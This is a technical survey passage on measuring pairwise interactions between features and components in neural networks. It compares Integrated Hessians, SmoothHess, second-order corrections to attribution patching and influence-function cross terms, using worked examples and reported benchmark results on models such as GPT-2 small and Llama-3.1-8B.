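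The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, a smooth version of XOR, shows the mismatch. It equals XOR at all four corners, and its exact interaction is $-2$. IH gives 0.5 to each main effect and $-0.5$ to each off-diagonal entry, so the two off-diagonal entries sum to $-1$, half the exact interaction.

### Speed and ranking tests

Janizek and colleagues timed IH on networks with five layers of 128 units and with 5, 50 or 500 input features. Each method had to score every pair of features on 1,000 samples. The slowest was the Shapley interaction index, which averages the double difference for a pair over all subsets of the other features. With 500 features, even an approximation using 200 random samples would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, and the researchers didn't finish that run. With many features, IH was also faster than several simpler methods that need a separate forward pass for each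 pair. In the 2020 preprint of the same title, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee also reported that IH was slower than existing methods when there were few features.

IH needs on the order of $kd^2$ network passes for $d$ features and $k$ points on the path, compared with $d^2$ for the simpler methods. Its speed comes from standard software that computes the rows of a Hessian in parallel on a graphics processor. Forward passes on different inputs can also run in batches, so the measured difference in speed partly reflects how well each method was implemented.

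For accuracy, Janizek and colleagues adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain:

1. Draw 10 independent features from a normal distribution, choose 20 of the 45 possible pairs, and make the label a weighted sum of one interaction function applied to each pair.
2. Train a three-layer network on the data. (Its predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with the labels.)
3. Rank the interactions with the method under test.
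4. Multiply the highest-ranked interaction in the label by random noise, retrain the network, and record its error. Repeat with the next interaction.

The faster the error rises, the better the method has identified the strongest interactions. The test covered five functions: the product, the maximum, the minimum, $\tanh(x_i+x_j)$ and $\cos(x_i+x_j)$. On all five, IH beat the Hessian at the input and three other fast methods, including ArchDetect, which uses squared double differences. IH did about as well as two Shapley-based methods that take far more computation.

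This is good evidence that averaging the Hessian along a path ranks interactions better than computing it at one point. But the ranking would be the same if every score were too small by the same factor. All 20 interactions in each data set had the same mathematical form, so the benchmark couldn't be used to check whether IH scores some forms lower than others.

### How IH divides a product

IH scores some functional forms lower. The simplest case is $f = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Here $I_{12} = 1$ and the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, but IH gives only $\tfrac14$ to each off-diagonal entry and the other half to the main effects, at $\tfrac14$ each.

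Doubling the off-diagonal total would fix this example but not others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, worked out how IH divides any product of powers. For $x_1^a x_2^b$, the two off-diagonal entries together receive

$$\frac{2ab}{(a+b)^2},$$

and the main effects receive $a^2/(a+b)^2$ and $b^2/(a+b)^2$. The exact interaction is 1 whatever the powers are, because the function is zero until both features are on.

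| Function | Exact interaction | IH, both off-diagonal entries | Mixed derivative, plain average on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| $x_1^9x_2$ | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| $x_1^2x_2^2$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The right multiplier is 2 for the first row and more than 5 for the third, so no fixed rescaling turns IH into $I_{ij}$. The last column gives the plain average of the mixed derivative along the line, without the weight $-u\ln u$, to separate the error due to the weight from the error due to using only the line. The plain average equals $I_{12}$ whenever the mixed derivative is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, as it is for the first three functions. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ the plain average is also wrong, because the average along the line differs from the average over the whole square.

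For the earlier polynomial with the added term $-2t_1^2t_2$, the exact interaction is $-0.5$ and the cross term at the clean run is 1.5. IH's off-diagonal entries add up to about $-0.14$, so averaging corrects the sign but gives less than a third of the true size. The plain average gives exactly $-0.5$.

With two features, the separate effects and the exact interaction also add up to the total change, so completeness doesn't require assigning part of the interaction to main effects. The disagreement is over whether a pure interaction, which vanishes when either feature is at its baseline, should contribute anything to main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require that it doesn't, and prove that only one full set of interaction scores satisfies this requirement along with completeness and two other mild conditions. In that set, the score for a pair of features is the exact interaction $I_{ij}$.

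They also propose an augmented version of IH that assigns single effects and pairwise interactions directly, and uses IH only to divide up interactions that involve three or more features. This fixes the scores, but it requires measuring the exact interaction of every pair, which is the computation that an estimate is supposed to avoid.

### Three meanings of "expected Hessian"

An expected Hessian can be an average over baselines, over data or over random noise. The three averages answer different questions.

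Janizek and colleagues use the name Expected Hessians for IH averaged over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. This is useful when no single input represents missing information. In a test on data with multiplicative interactions, averaging over baselines identified interactions better than any single baseline, and real training examples worked better than random values within each feature's range. Each sample uses a new baseline and a new point on the path, and fewer than 300 samples, often about 50, were enough for the scores to add up approximately to the change in output. Expected Hessians uses the same weights as IH, so it divides a product between main effects and interactions in the same way.

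Averaging over baselines doesn't require derivatives. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris define an interaction as the part of the output that remains after subtracting the average output and the average effect of each input. For $f = xy$ with independent inputs, the interaction at $(x_0, y_0)$ is $(x_0 - \bar{x})(y_0 - \bar{y})$, where the bars denote averages. This equals the exact interaction averaged over independently drawn baselines, and the corresponding IH entries would each be a quarter of it.

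**Data.** Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, wanted to know which pairs of features interact across a whole data set, as geneticists do when they study pairs of genes. They compute the Hessian at each data point, with no path and no baseline, and combine the results in one of three ways:

- The average of the absolute values rarely misses an interaction, but it also adds up noise and so produces the most false positives.
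- The absolute value of the average cancels noise, but it also cancels real interactions that are positive in some regions and negative in others.
- A grouped version sorts the data into clusters, takes the absolute value of the average in each cluster, and then averages over clusters.

Using more clusters reduces missed interactions but increases false ones. In a simulation with 8 features and 7 true interactions, the version with 11 clusters ranked the true interactions clearly better than the competing methods.

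The same choice arises when researchers average interactions between components over many prompts. Two heads that interact at $+0.5$ on half the prompts and $-0.5$ on the other half have an average interaction of zero. Averaging point Hessians over more data also doesn't help if the output is flat around every data point, as in the XOR example, because each Hessian is then zero.

The third type averages the Hessian over small random noise added to one input. It is used mainly for networks with ReLU activations, where ordinary Hessians fail completely.

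### ReLU networks have no curvature to average

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,z)$, whose graph is two straight lines joined at $z=0$. A network made of ReLU units and linear layers is therefore linear within each of many regions, so its second derivatives are zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries.

Such a network can still have strong interactions. The single unit $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ computes AND on binary features, giving 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The exact interaction is 1, but the Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, where the slope jumps. A randomly chosen point has probability zero of falling on that line, so averaging the Hessian over such points gives zero, however many are used.

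The problem doesn't arise in GPT-2's MLPs because they use the smooth GeLU function. A transformer with ReLU MLPs would still have some curvature from attention and normalisation, so its Hessian would look usable but omit any contribution from the ReLU kinks.

Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus,

$$s_c(z) = \frac{1}{c}\log\left(1+e^{cz}\right),$$

which approaches ReLU as $c$ grows. Softplus spreads the jump in slope over a width of roughly $1/c$, which gives sample points a chance to land on it. The network needs no retraining, and earlier work found that the replacement hardly changes outputs or first-order attributions. For Integrated Gradients the replacement has a firm theoretical basis: Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that attributions for ReLU networks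 coincide with those for their softplus approximations.

A large $c$ keeps the network close to the original but concentrates the curvature in a narrow band that sample points easily miss. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues proved that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows no faster than $c^2$. Smoothing also does not change IH's weights. For the AND unit, each off-diagonal entry approaches $\tfrac14\ln 2$, or about 0.17, as $c$ grows, so their sum approaches about 0.35, while the exact interaction is 1.

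Replacing ReLU with softplus remains common. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of interacting features in image classifiers, does this before computing the Hessian. It uses the Hessian only to detect interacting pairs, not to score their importance, partly because the Hessian can understate an interaction's strength.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its units. They replace $f(x)$ with its average over inputs $x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, and take the Hessian of this averaged function. Averaging the function first and differentiating afterwards makes the difference, because the average has no kinks. An extension of a result called Stein's lemma then gives the Hessian from ordinary gradients:

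$$\nabla^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Sigma^{-1}\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

A single ReLU at its kink shows how this works. Positive noise gives a gradient of 1 and negative noise gives a gradient of 0, so the noise and the gradient are correlated. Dividing the average of their product by the noise variance gives $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is about 0.4 when $\sigma$ is 1 and about 4 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, so the estimated curvature depends heavily on the amount of noise.

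Torop and colleagues argue that softplus gives poor control over which surrounding points count, because it smooths every internal unit separately. They tested this with a network trained to output $Kx_1x_2$, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 and $-10$ in the four quadrants. A method that treats all directions equally should give an interaction of 2.5 at the centre, the average of the four values. SmoothHess gave 2.5 at every noise level except the smallest, while the softplus Hessian matched it only over a narrow range of $c$.

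They then built second-order approximations of image classifiers and measured the error within a given distance of the input. SmoothHess, with first-order terms smoothed in the same way, had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of data set, output and distance, even though they tried only three noise levels for it and more than a hundred values of $c$ for softplus. For the predicted class in one classifier of small photographs, the mean squared error at the shortest distance was 0.00098 with SmoothHess, 0.0021 with softplus and 0.013 with smoothed gradients alone.

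These results support SmoothHess as a description of the area around an input, but the patching interaction $I_{ij}$ depends only on the square between the clean and corrupted values. Noise centred on the clean run often falls outside this square, because it moves an activation away from its corrupted value as often as towards it. Centring the noise in its middle would match the square better, but each pair would then need its own centre, so pairs could not share gradients. The full table is also large, with about 10 billion entries at the usual ImageNet image size.

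### Early tests on language models

IH had mixed results in the first systematic comparison on language tasks. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small recurrent networks to recognise artificial languages with perfect accuracy. The networks could only solve the task by using the grammar, so the researchers knew which symbols had to interact. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the interaction between a symbol and its true partner, where chance would give about 0.5.

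In the simplest language, a string was valid if its first two symbols matched. The plain Hessian scored 0.93. Integrated Hessians scored 0.81 with a baseline of zeros, a perfect 1.00 with baselines drawn from valid strings, and 0.31 with baselines drawn from invalid ones. The choice of baseline affected the score more than the choice between a Hessian at one point and an average.

A harder language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets. The plain Hessian scored 0.41, below chance, and IH scored 0.59 with a baseline of zeros. IH did best, at 0.84, with a baseline that replaced each bracket with its counterpart of the other type, which changes every symbol but keeps the string valid. With this baseline, removing both symbols and recording the joint effect scored a perfect 1.00.

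Jumelet and Zuidema also tested RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer, on judging whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and the word it depends on grammatically. IH scored 0.58 with zeros and 0.52 with padding tokens, close to chance. Removing both words scored up to 0.76, and the Shapley interaction index up to 0.75. They left out the full Hessian because it took too much computation.

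These tests used small or old models and measured only rankings. The RoBERTa result is the hardest to interpret, because the model may not rely on grammatical dependencies in the way the test assumes. The joint effect of removing two words also includes their separate effects, so a high score for that method isn't evidence that it measures interactions. The clearest lesson is that the baseline matters, since IH did best on the bracket language when its baseline was a bracket swap, which resembles a well-matched corrupted prompt.

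### From input features to components

Activation patching supplies a natural baseline for components, since each one has a clean and a corrupted activation. In terms of $F(t)$, the baseline is $t = 0$ and the input is $t = (1,\dots,1)$. IH then gives the pair $i$ and $j$ a score of

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial t_i\,\partial t_j}(u,\dots,u)\,du.$$

The result depends on which run is the baseline, because the weight peaks nearer the baseline than the other end of the path. For $F = t_1^2t_2$, the off-diagonal entries sum to 0.44 if the path starts at the clean run and 0.56 if it starts at the corrupted run. The exact interaction is 1 in both directions because both use the same four corners.

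The path matters more. If one component moves from clean to corrupted while the others stay clean, its integrated gradients (IG) attribution is exactly its patching effect. If all components move together, its attribution also includes a share of its interactions with the others, as the joint midpoint gradient does.

Zhang and Wang use the one-component version as a comparison method and distinguish it from an all-at-once version used in circuit discovery. The one-component version needs a separate series of gradients for each head. At ten steps per head, they estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. An exact patch would take far less computation.

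The same is true of pairs, because patching both components jointly takes less computation than averaging their mixed derivative over the pair's square. Averaged Hessians can save computation only when all pairs share the same points, which requires moving all the components together.

On that shared path, the score for a pair also includes interactions with other components. For example, if $F = t_1t_2t_3$, patching components 1 and 2 while component 3 is clean has no effect, so $I_{12} = 0$. But IH gives the two off-diagonal entries for that pair a total of $\tfrac29$, because component 3 is partly corrupted along the path. This can be an advantage when explaining the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs, since the three-way term contributes to it, but it is an error when measuring the effect of changing only two components.

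Components also differ from input features because one can feed another. Suppose component 2 copies component 1, and both have an activation of 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Shifting component 1 by 1 moves component 2 to 1, and adding component 2's own shift moves it to 2. The shared path therefore ends in a state that neither prompt produces, and by completeness, the scores add up to the change in the metric between the clean run and that state. Limiting the table to heads in the same layer avoids this problem. MacLeod and colleagues suggest treating components as inputs to a "treefied" model, in which shared parts of the network become separate copies that researchers can change independently.

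## The case for a second-order correction to attribution patching

The simplest way to use second derivatives is to add the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion to attribution patching, with all derivatives taken at the clean run. Zhang and Wang worked out this correction for components patched one at a time, and it often makes the components' scores much more accurate. The same expansion also estimates every pairwise interaction, but their correction omits those terms.

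### The expansion for a group

Let $F(S)$ be the metric when $t_i = 1$ for every component in a group $S$ and $t_i = 0$ for the rest. To second order,

$$F(S) - F(0) \approx \sum_{i \in S} g_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i \cdot H_{ii} \cdot \delta_i + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i<j}} \delta_i \cdot H_{ij} \cdot \delta_j.$$

In the second-order estimate, each component contributes its attribution patching score $g_i$ plus half its self-curvature, and each pair contributes one cross term. A group of 20 heads has 20 self-curvatures and 190 cross terms. If all of these were 0.01, the self-curvatures would add 0.1 to the estimate and the cross terms would add 1.9. In practice, cross terms of opposite sign partly cancel, but they aren't guaranteed to cancel completely.

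For a group of two, subtracting the separate patches' estimates from the joint estimate leaves only the cross term, so this term is the second-order estimate of $I_{ij}$. A method that corrects only self-curvature still estimates every pairwise interaction as zero, as uncorrected attribution patching does.

### Where cross terms arise in a transformer

A cross term arises only where the effects of two patches combine nonlinearly. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, identify these places for any network without loops. They shift the output of each node and let later nodes recompute, as in the definition of $F(t)$. The second derivative for a pair of nodes can come from the function that turns the network's output into a single number, or from nodes inside the network that both shifts reach. Addition is linear, so the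 running sum in the residual stream doesn't create cross terms by itself.

A logit difference is linear in the logits, so all of its cross terms arise inside the network. A log-probability adds curvature from the final softmax. Zhang and Wang compared metrics on neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and found that correcting self-curvature removed 72% of the error for a raw logit but only 62% for a log-probability.

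Inside a transformer, cross terms come from several operations:

- **Query-key products.** An attention head scores an earlier word by multiplying a query vector by that word's key vector. If one patch changes the query by $\Delta q$ and another changes the key by $\Delta k$, the joint patch adds $\Delta q \cdot \Delta k$ to the score, which neither patch adds alone. The head then multiplies attention weights by value vectors, which couples patches in the same way.
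- **Softmax.** A head's attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one score raises the other weights. *GIM* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and argues that it leads both ablations and gradients to underestimate important components. Suppose two words with scores of 5 carry the same information, and a third word with a score of 0 doesn't. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the total weight on the two informative words by only 0.003, but lowering both reduces it by 0.33.
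- **Activation functions and gating.** In GPT-2, two patches that reach the same neuron interact because the GeLU function is curved. The MLPs in Llama, Qwen and Gemma also multiply two functions of their input, one of which acts as a gate. One patch can therefore open the gate while another changes what passes through it.
- **Normalisation.** Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size, which couples everything that any component has written to it.

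Normalisation can make two heads interact even if nothing else connects them. Suppose patching head $i$ lowers the logit difference by 2, and patching head $j$ increases the norm of the residual stream by 10% just before the final normalisation. With $j$ patched, head $i$'s contribution is divided by 1.1, so patching $i$ lowers the logit difference by only 1.82, which gives an interaction of $+0.18$. This effect should be small for most single heads, because their patches are nearly perpendicular to the residual stream.

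### Correcting one component

For a single component, the error of attribution patching is half the self-curvature plus a remainder. Zhang and Wang compute the first part exactly and add it to the score:

1. Run the clean prompt and a backward pass, keeping the record of the gradient's computation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply the gradient by the patch direction $\delta_i$, which gives the attribution patching score $g_i$.
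3. Run a second backward pass from $g_i$ to the component's activation. The result is the Hessian-vector product $H_{ii}\delta_i$.
4. Multiply this vector by $\delta_i$, halve the result and add it to $g_i$.

After the second-order correction, the only error left is the Taylor remainder, whose bound grows with the cube of the patch's length. Halving a small patch therefore divides the bound by eight, while the error of ordinary attribution patching typically falls by a factor of four. To test the bound, Zhang and Wang used Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each patch to estimate how fast the curvature changes. The actual error was within the resulting bound for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some violations are unsurprising, because three points can miss where the curvature changes fastest. In GPT-2 small, the violations were concentrated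 in the first layer, where the curvature changed fastest.

For a large patch, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose the metric along one component's patch is $f(s) = e^{-4s}$, so the full patch changes it by $-0.98$. Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean run and estimates a change of $-4$. The self-curvature there is 16, and adding half of it gives $+4$, which has the wrong sign. This happens because the curve flattens quickly, while the correction applies the initial curvature to the whole patch.

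The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps. It recomputes the gradient and the self-curvature at the start of each step, estimates the change over that step, and sums these estimates. This reduces the bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$. In the example, five steps give $-0.86$, close to the true $-0.98$.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patches of attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives this error for the Mary-and-John task and for factual prompts, where the model has to complete a statement of fact.

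| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
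| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Not run |

On the Mary-and-John task, a five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error, while five steps left the error slightly below its original level.

Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small shows how the correction can change a ranking. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction gives 0.404 and ranks it 12th, so a researcher checking the top 15 would find it. The corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect.

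On factual prompts, the one-step correction improved the estimates for most heads but helped little for the heads that matter most. Across all heads in Gemma-2-2B, it cut the median relative error from 7.4% to 0.8%. But most heads have small effects, and the error on the top five fell only from 51.71% to 43.16%.

Higher-order curvature doesn't seem to explain the remaining error. Integrated Gradients (IG) along one head's own patch should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M's Mary-and-John task, however, its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Zhang and Wang attribute the errors on Pythia-410M to patches too large for a Taylor expansion, which explains the one-step result but not why IG stopped improving. On the factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, IG and the five-step correction had almost identical errors, which suggests that both had converged,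 but to values far from the exact patches. The gradients and the patches may have covered different token positions, for example, or rounding may have affected one of them. If so, these factual results are weak evidence about the value of second-order terms.

### Curvature in the component or in later layers

Zhang and Wang argue that the error of attribution patching comes mainly from how later layers respond to a patch, not from the patched component itself. As evidence, they patched the input $z$ to an MLP neuron's activation function $f$ and compared the metric's second derivative with $f''(z)$. Across three models, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A local correction of $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

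But this comparison omits a factor. If $a = f(z)$ is the neuron's output and $M$ is the metric, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{da} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{da^2}.$$

The neuron's own contribution to the curvature is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $dM/da$, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output. That sensitivity varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so $f''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the full curvature even if later layers added none.

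Other results in the same paper suggest that the neuron's own curvature matters most. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when Zhang and Wang patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched after it. The metric is therefore close to linear in a typical neuron's output, and most of the error must come from the activation function. Patching the output instead of the input avoids this error without second derivatives.

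The argument is sound for attention heads because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any curvature has to come from later operations. A correction based only on the head itself would miss that curvature.

### Flagging unreliable scores

The self-curvature also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score for each component,

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{|\delta_i \cdot H_{ii} \cdot \delta_i|}{2|g_i|},$$

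which is the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate. A value near zero means that attribution patching is probably accurate. A value near 1 means that the correction could double the estimate or cancel it. Head 11 of layer 4 scores 1.32.

In a test on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the measurements, including 89% of those in which attribution patching was off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged measurements had errors that large.

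Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those flagged by a high score. On GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 captured 91% of the improvement from correcting every head, with a reported 26% of the computation. That 26% can't include calculating the score exactly for every head, because the score contains the self-curvature, and anyone who has calculated it already has the one-step correction and only needs to add it. Screening can still save computation if the flagged components then receive a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

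The later work by Zhang and colleagues uses exact patches. They point out that choosing which components to measure requires only the likely size of each error, while correcting an unmeasured component also requires the error's sign. A component whose error is large but changes sign from prompt to prompt is therefore worth measuring, even though a fixed correction would not help.

The reliability score isn't a test for interactions, because component 2 in the first polynomial has a score of zero but still interacts with component 1. Zhang and Wang's proof for their screening procedure doesn't cover interactions either, because it bounds the error in the sum of the separate effects, not in the joint effect.

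Better scores for individual connections can still help find circuits. Zhang and Wang used a benchmark that keeps a model's highest-scoring connections and disables the rest. Circuits found with five-step scores behaved more like the full model than circuits found with first-order scores in five of six combinations of model and task, all except Gemma-2-2B on the Mary-and-John task. Each score describes one connection in isolation, so these gains come from a better ranking, not from estimating interactions. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate estimates of separate effects don't guarantee a circuit that works when its parts are changed together.

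### One product for all components

A Hessian-vector product can return cross terms as well as self-curvature. In the first polynomial, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A product along component 1's patch gives the first column, $(2, 1.5)$, which contains component 1's self-curvature and its cross term with component 2. In a network, the second backward pass can also continue to every component's activation, not just the patched one. One product per component is therefore enough to measure all the cross terms, because each product returns that component's cross terms with all the others. Zhang and Wang write that the number of products would instead grow with the square of the number of components.

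It is tempting to save even more by taking a single product along all the patch directions at once. The entry for component $i$ is then a row sum,

$$\delta_i \cdot H_{ii} \cdot \delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i \cdot H_{ij} \cdot \delta_j,$$

which mixes its self-curvature with its cross terms. In the polynomial, the row sums are 3.5 and 1.5. Adding half of each to the attribution scores of $-3$ and $-2$ gives $-1.25$ for both components, the same values as the joint midpoint gradient. The true effects are both $-2$. Attribution patching was already exact for component 2, so the supposed correction makes it worse.

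Row sums do give the right answer for a joint patch. Half their total is 2.5, and adding this to the first-order estimate of $-5$ gives the true joint effect of $-2.5$. For any group, one product along its members' patch directions gives the complete second-order correction, but it doesn't show which pairs are responsible.

Zhang and Wang describe their computation in two incompatible ways. Their definitions use one component's self-curvature at a time, and they count the compute required per component. But an appendix describes computing a single product for all components and extracting each component's correction from it. Taken literally, that procedure gives row sums, which include interactions between components as well as self-curvature.

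Their results don't settle which version they used. On Pythia-410M, computing the correction for all components together took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching, which fits one shared product much better than hundreds of separate ones. But the five-step errors are very close to those of IG applied to one head at a time, which would be surprising if the estimates included cross terms.

The function $F = t_1t_2$ provides a small test of what an implementation computes. Patching either component alone has no effect and both self-curvatures are zero, so correct code should return a correction of 0 for each component, while code that uses row sums will return $\tfrac12$.

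Random signs offer a way to separate the two parts without a product for every component. Multiply each patch direction by a random sign $z_i = \pm1$, compute one product along all of them, and multiply entry $i$ by $z_i$. Writing $H_{ij}$ for the cross term, the result is

$$H_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} z_i z_j H_{ij}.$$

The cross terms change sign at random and average out over repeated draws, leaving the self-curvature. The variance of one draw is the sum of the squared cross terms, so components with strong interactions need the most draws. Zhang and colleagues use such estimates as an alternative to exact patches when learning which components attribution patching gets wrong.

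### The comparisons with path methods

Zhang and Wang report that the five-step correction beat Integrated Hessians (IH) on all nine tasks where they ran both. They explain that IH gives the self-curvature a coefficient of about a quarter, but the correction needs a half.

That explanation holds only if part of IH is missing. By completeness, the full IH score for a single component equals its exact patching effect, as its IG score does. For a quadratic $f(s) = gs + \tfrac12hs^2$, IH's first-order part averages the slope and gives $g + \tfrac14h$. Its second-order part adds the other $\tfrac14h$, which brings the total to the exact effect, $g + \tfrac12h$.

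The baseline therefore seems to add IH's second-order part to the ordinary clean gradient, which would give only half of the correction. The results are consistent with this. On GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, the IH baseline had an error of 10.15%, close to 10.52%, the midpoint between the errors of attribution patching and the five-step correction. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the baseline's error was 8.13% and the midpoint was 8.87%. The comparison shows that a truncated version of IH does badly on single components, but it is not evidence against the full method.

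The comparison with IG has a different problem, which is that the compute times don't match the pass counts. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang report results for the five-step correction but treat IG as infeasible, at about 25 GPU-days per task. By their own count, five correction steps and ten IG steps each need 10 backward passes per head, or 10,240 per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, so the two should take about equally long. The one-step correction should take a fifth of that time, or about 5 GPU-days, but its reported time was 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

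The appendix attributes this gap to sharing one Hessian-vector product across all heads. The all-at-once version of IG also shares passes, but Zhang and Wang reject it as a baseline because it mixes in interactions between heads. A shared Hessian-vector product has the same problem. To measure each head's separate effect, both methods need separate work for each head, and the researchers already had to run exact patches, which take less compute, to calculate the errors.

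### Cross terms between training examples

Second-order cross terms have already helped with the related problem of estimating interactions between training examples instead of components. Influence functions estimate how removing an example and retraining would change a quantity such as the loss on held-out data. The usual estimate for a group sums the individual influences, so it counts the overlap between two near-duplicates twice.

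Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a pairwise term. Let $f$ be the held-out loss and $H_f$ its Hessian with respect to the model's parameters. Removing example $i$ from a training set of $N$ examples shifts the trained parameters by approximately $u_i/N$. Their estimate for removing a group $S$ is

$$\frac1N \sum_{i \in S} \nabla f \cdot u_i + \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i,j \in S} u_i \cdot H_f \cdot u_j.$$

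This has the same form as the expansion for a group of patches, with $u_i/N$ in place of $\delta_i$ and a double sum that counts each pair twice. For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues prove that the sign of the term depends on whether two similar examples have the same label. Adding both examples helps less than the sum of their separate influences if the labels match, and more if they differ.

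The approximation is rougher than for components because $u_i$ is a first-order estimate of the parameter shift that retraining would cause, whereas a patch direction is known exactly. The formula includes the curvature of the loss but omits the second-order part of the parameter shift. An earlier method included the second-order shift but omitted the curvature, and its accuracy fell on nonlinear models.

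Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining without each group, on six combinations of data set and model ranging from logistic regression to a small image classifier. Estimates that included the pairwise term ranked the groups substantially better than first-order influence did. They also used the pairwise term to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, and it gave the best results on five of seven tasks. Choosing data by first-order influence did worse than choosing it at random. The experiments tested whole groups, so they support including the pairwise term but don't show that the estimate for any one pair is accurate.

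The selection method could also work for components. It adds one example at a time, scoring each candidate by its own influence, half its self-curvature and its cross terms with the examples already chosen. For components, if a group $S$ is already patched, the second-order estimate of the extra effect of patching $i$ is

$$g_i + \tfrac12\,\delta_i \cdot H_{ii} \cdot \delta_i + \sum_{j \in S} \delta_i \cdot H_{ij} \cdot \delta_j.$$

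One Hessian-vector product along the patch directions in $S$ gives the last sum for every candidate. A researcher could use these sums to find components that matter only in combination with those already in the group, which ranking components by their separate effects would miss.

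## The case for measuring interactions exactly

Estimates from derivatives at the clean run work best when interactions are small and the mixed derivative stays steady along each patch. In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, these conditions often fail. Some interactions are larger than the single-head effects they modify, and the same head can help or harm the prediction depending on which other heads are working. Exact patches measure these effects without assuming anything about the shape of the metric.

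### One head against the rest of the model

A component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this by comparing four runs.

Let $F(\text{rest})$ be the metric after patching everything that bypasses component $i$. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream entering its layer and the other heads in that layer. Let $F(\text{all})$ be the metric after patching both the component and its bypass. If we count each effect as the amount by which the clean activation raises the metric, the noising effect is $F(0) - F(i)$ and the denoising effect is $F(\text{rest}) - F(\text{all})$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

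$$F(\text{all}) - F(i) - F(\text{rest}) + F(0).$$

This is the formula for $I_{ij}$, with the rest of the model in place of component $j$.

Like $I_{ij}$, this interaction is an average of second derivatives. Just after component $i$, the residual stream is the sum of the component's output and its bypass, so the residual streams of the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram. The interaction equals $\delta_i \cdot \bar H \cdot \delta_{\text{rest}}$, where $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the change in the bypass and $\bar H$ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ changes almost the whole residual stream. Nanda found that first-order estimates are poor for this kind of patch.

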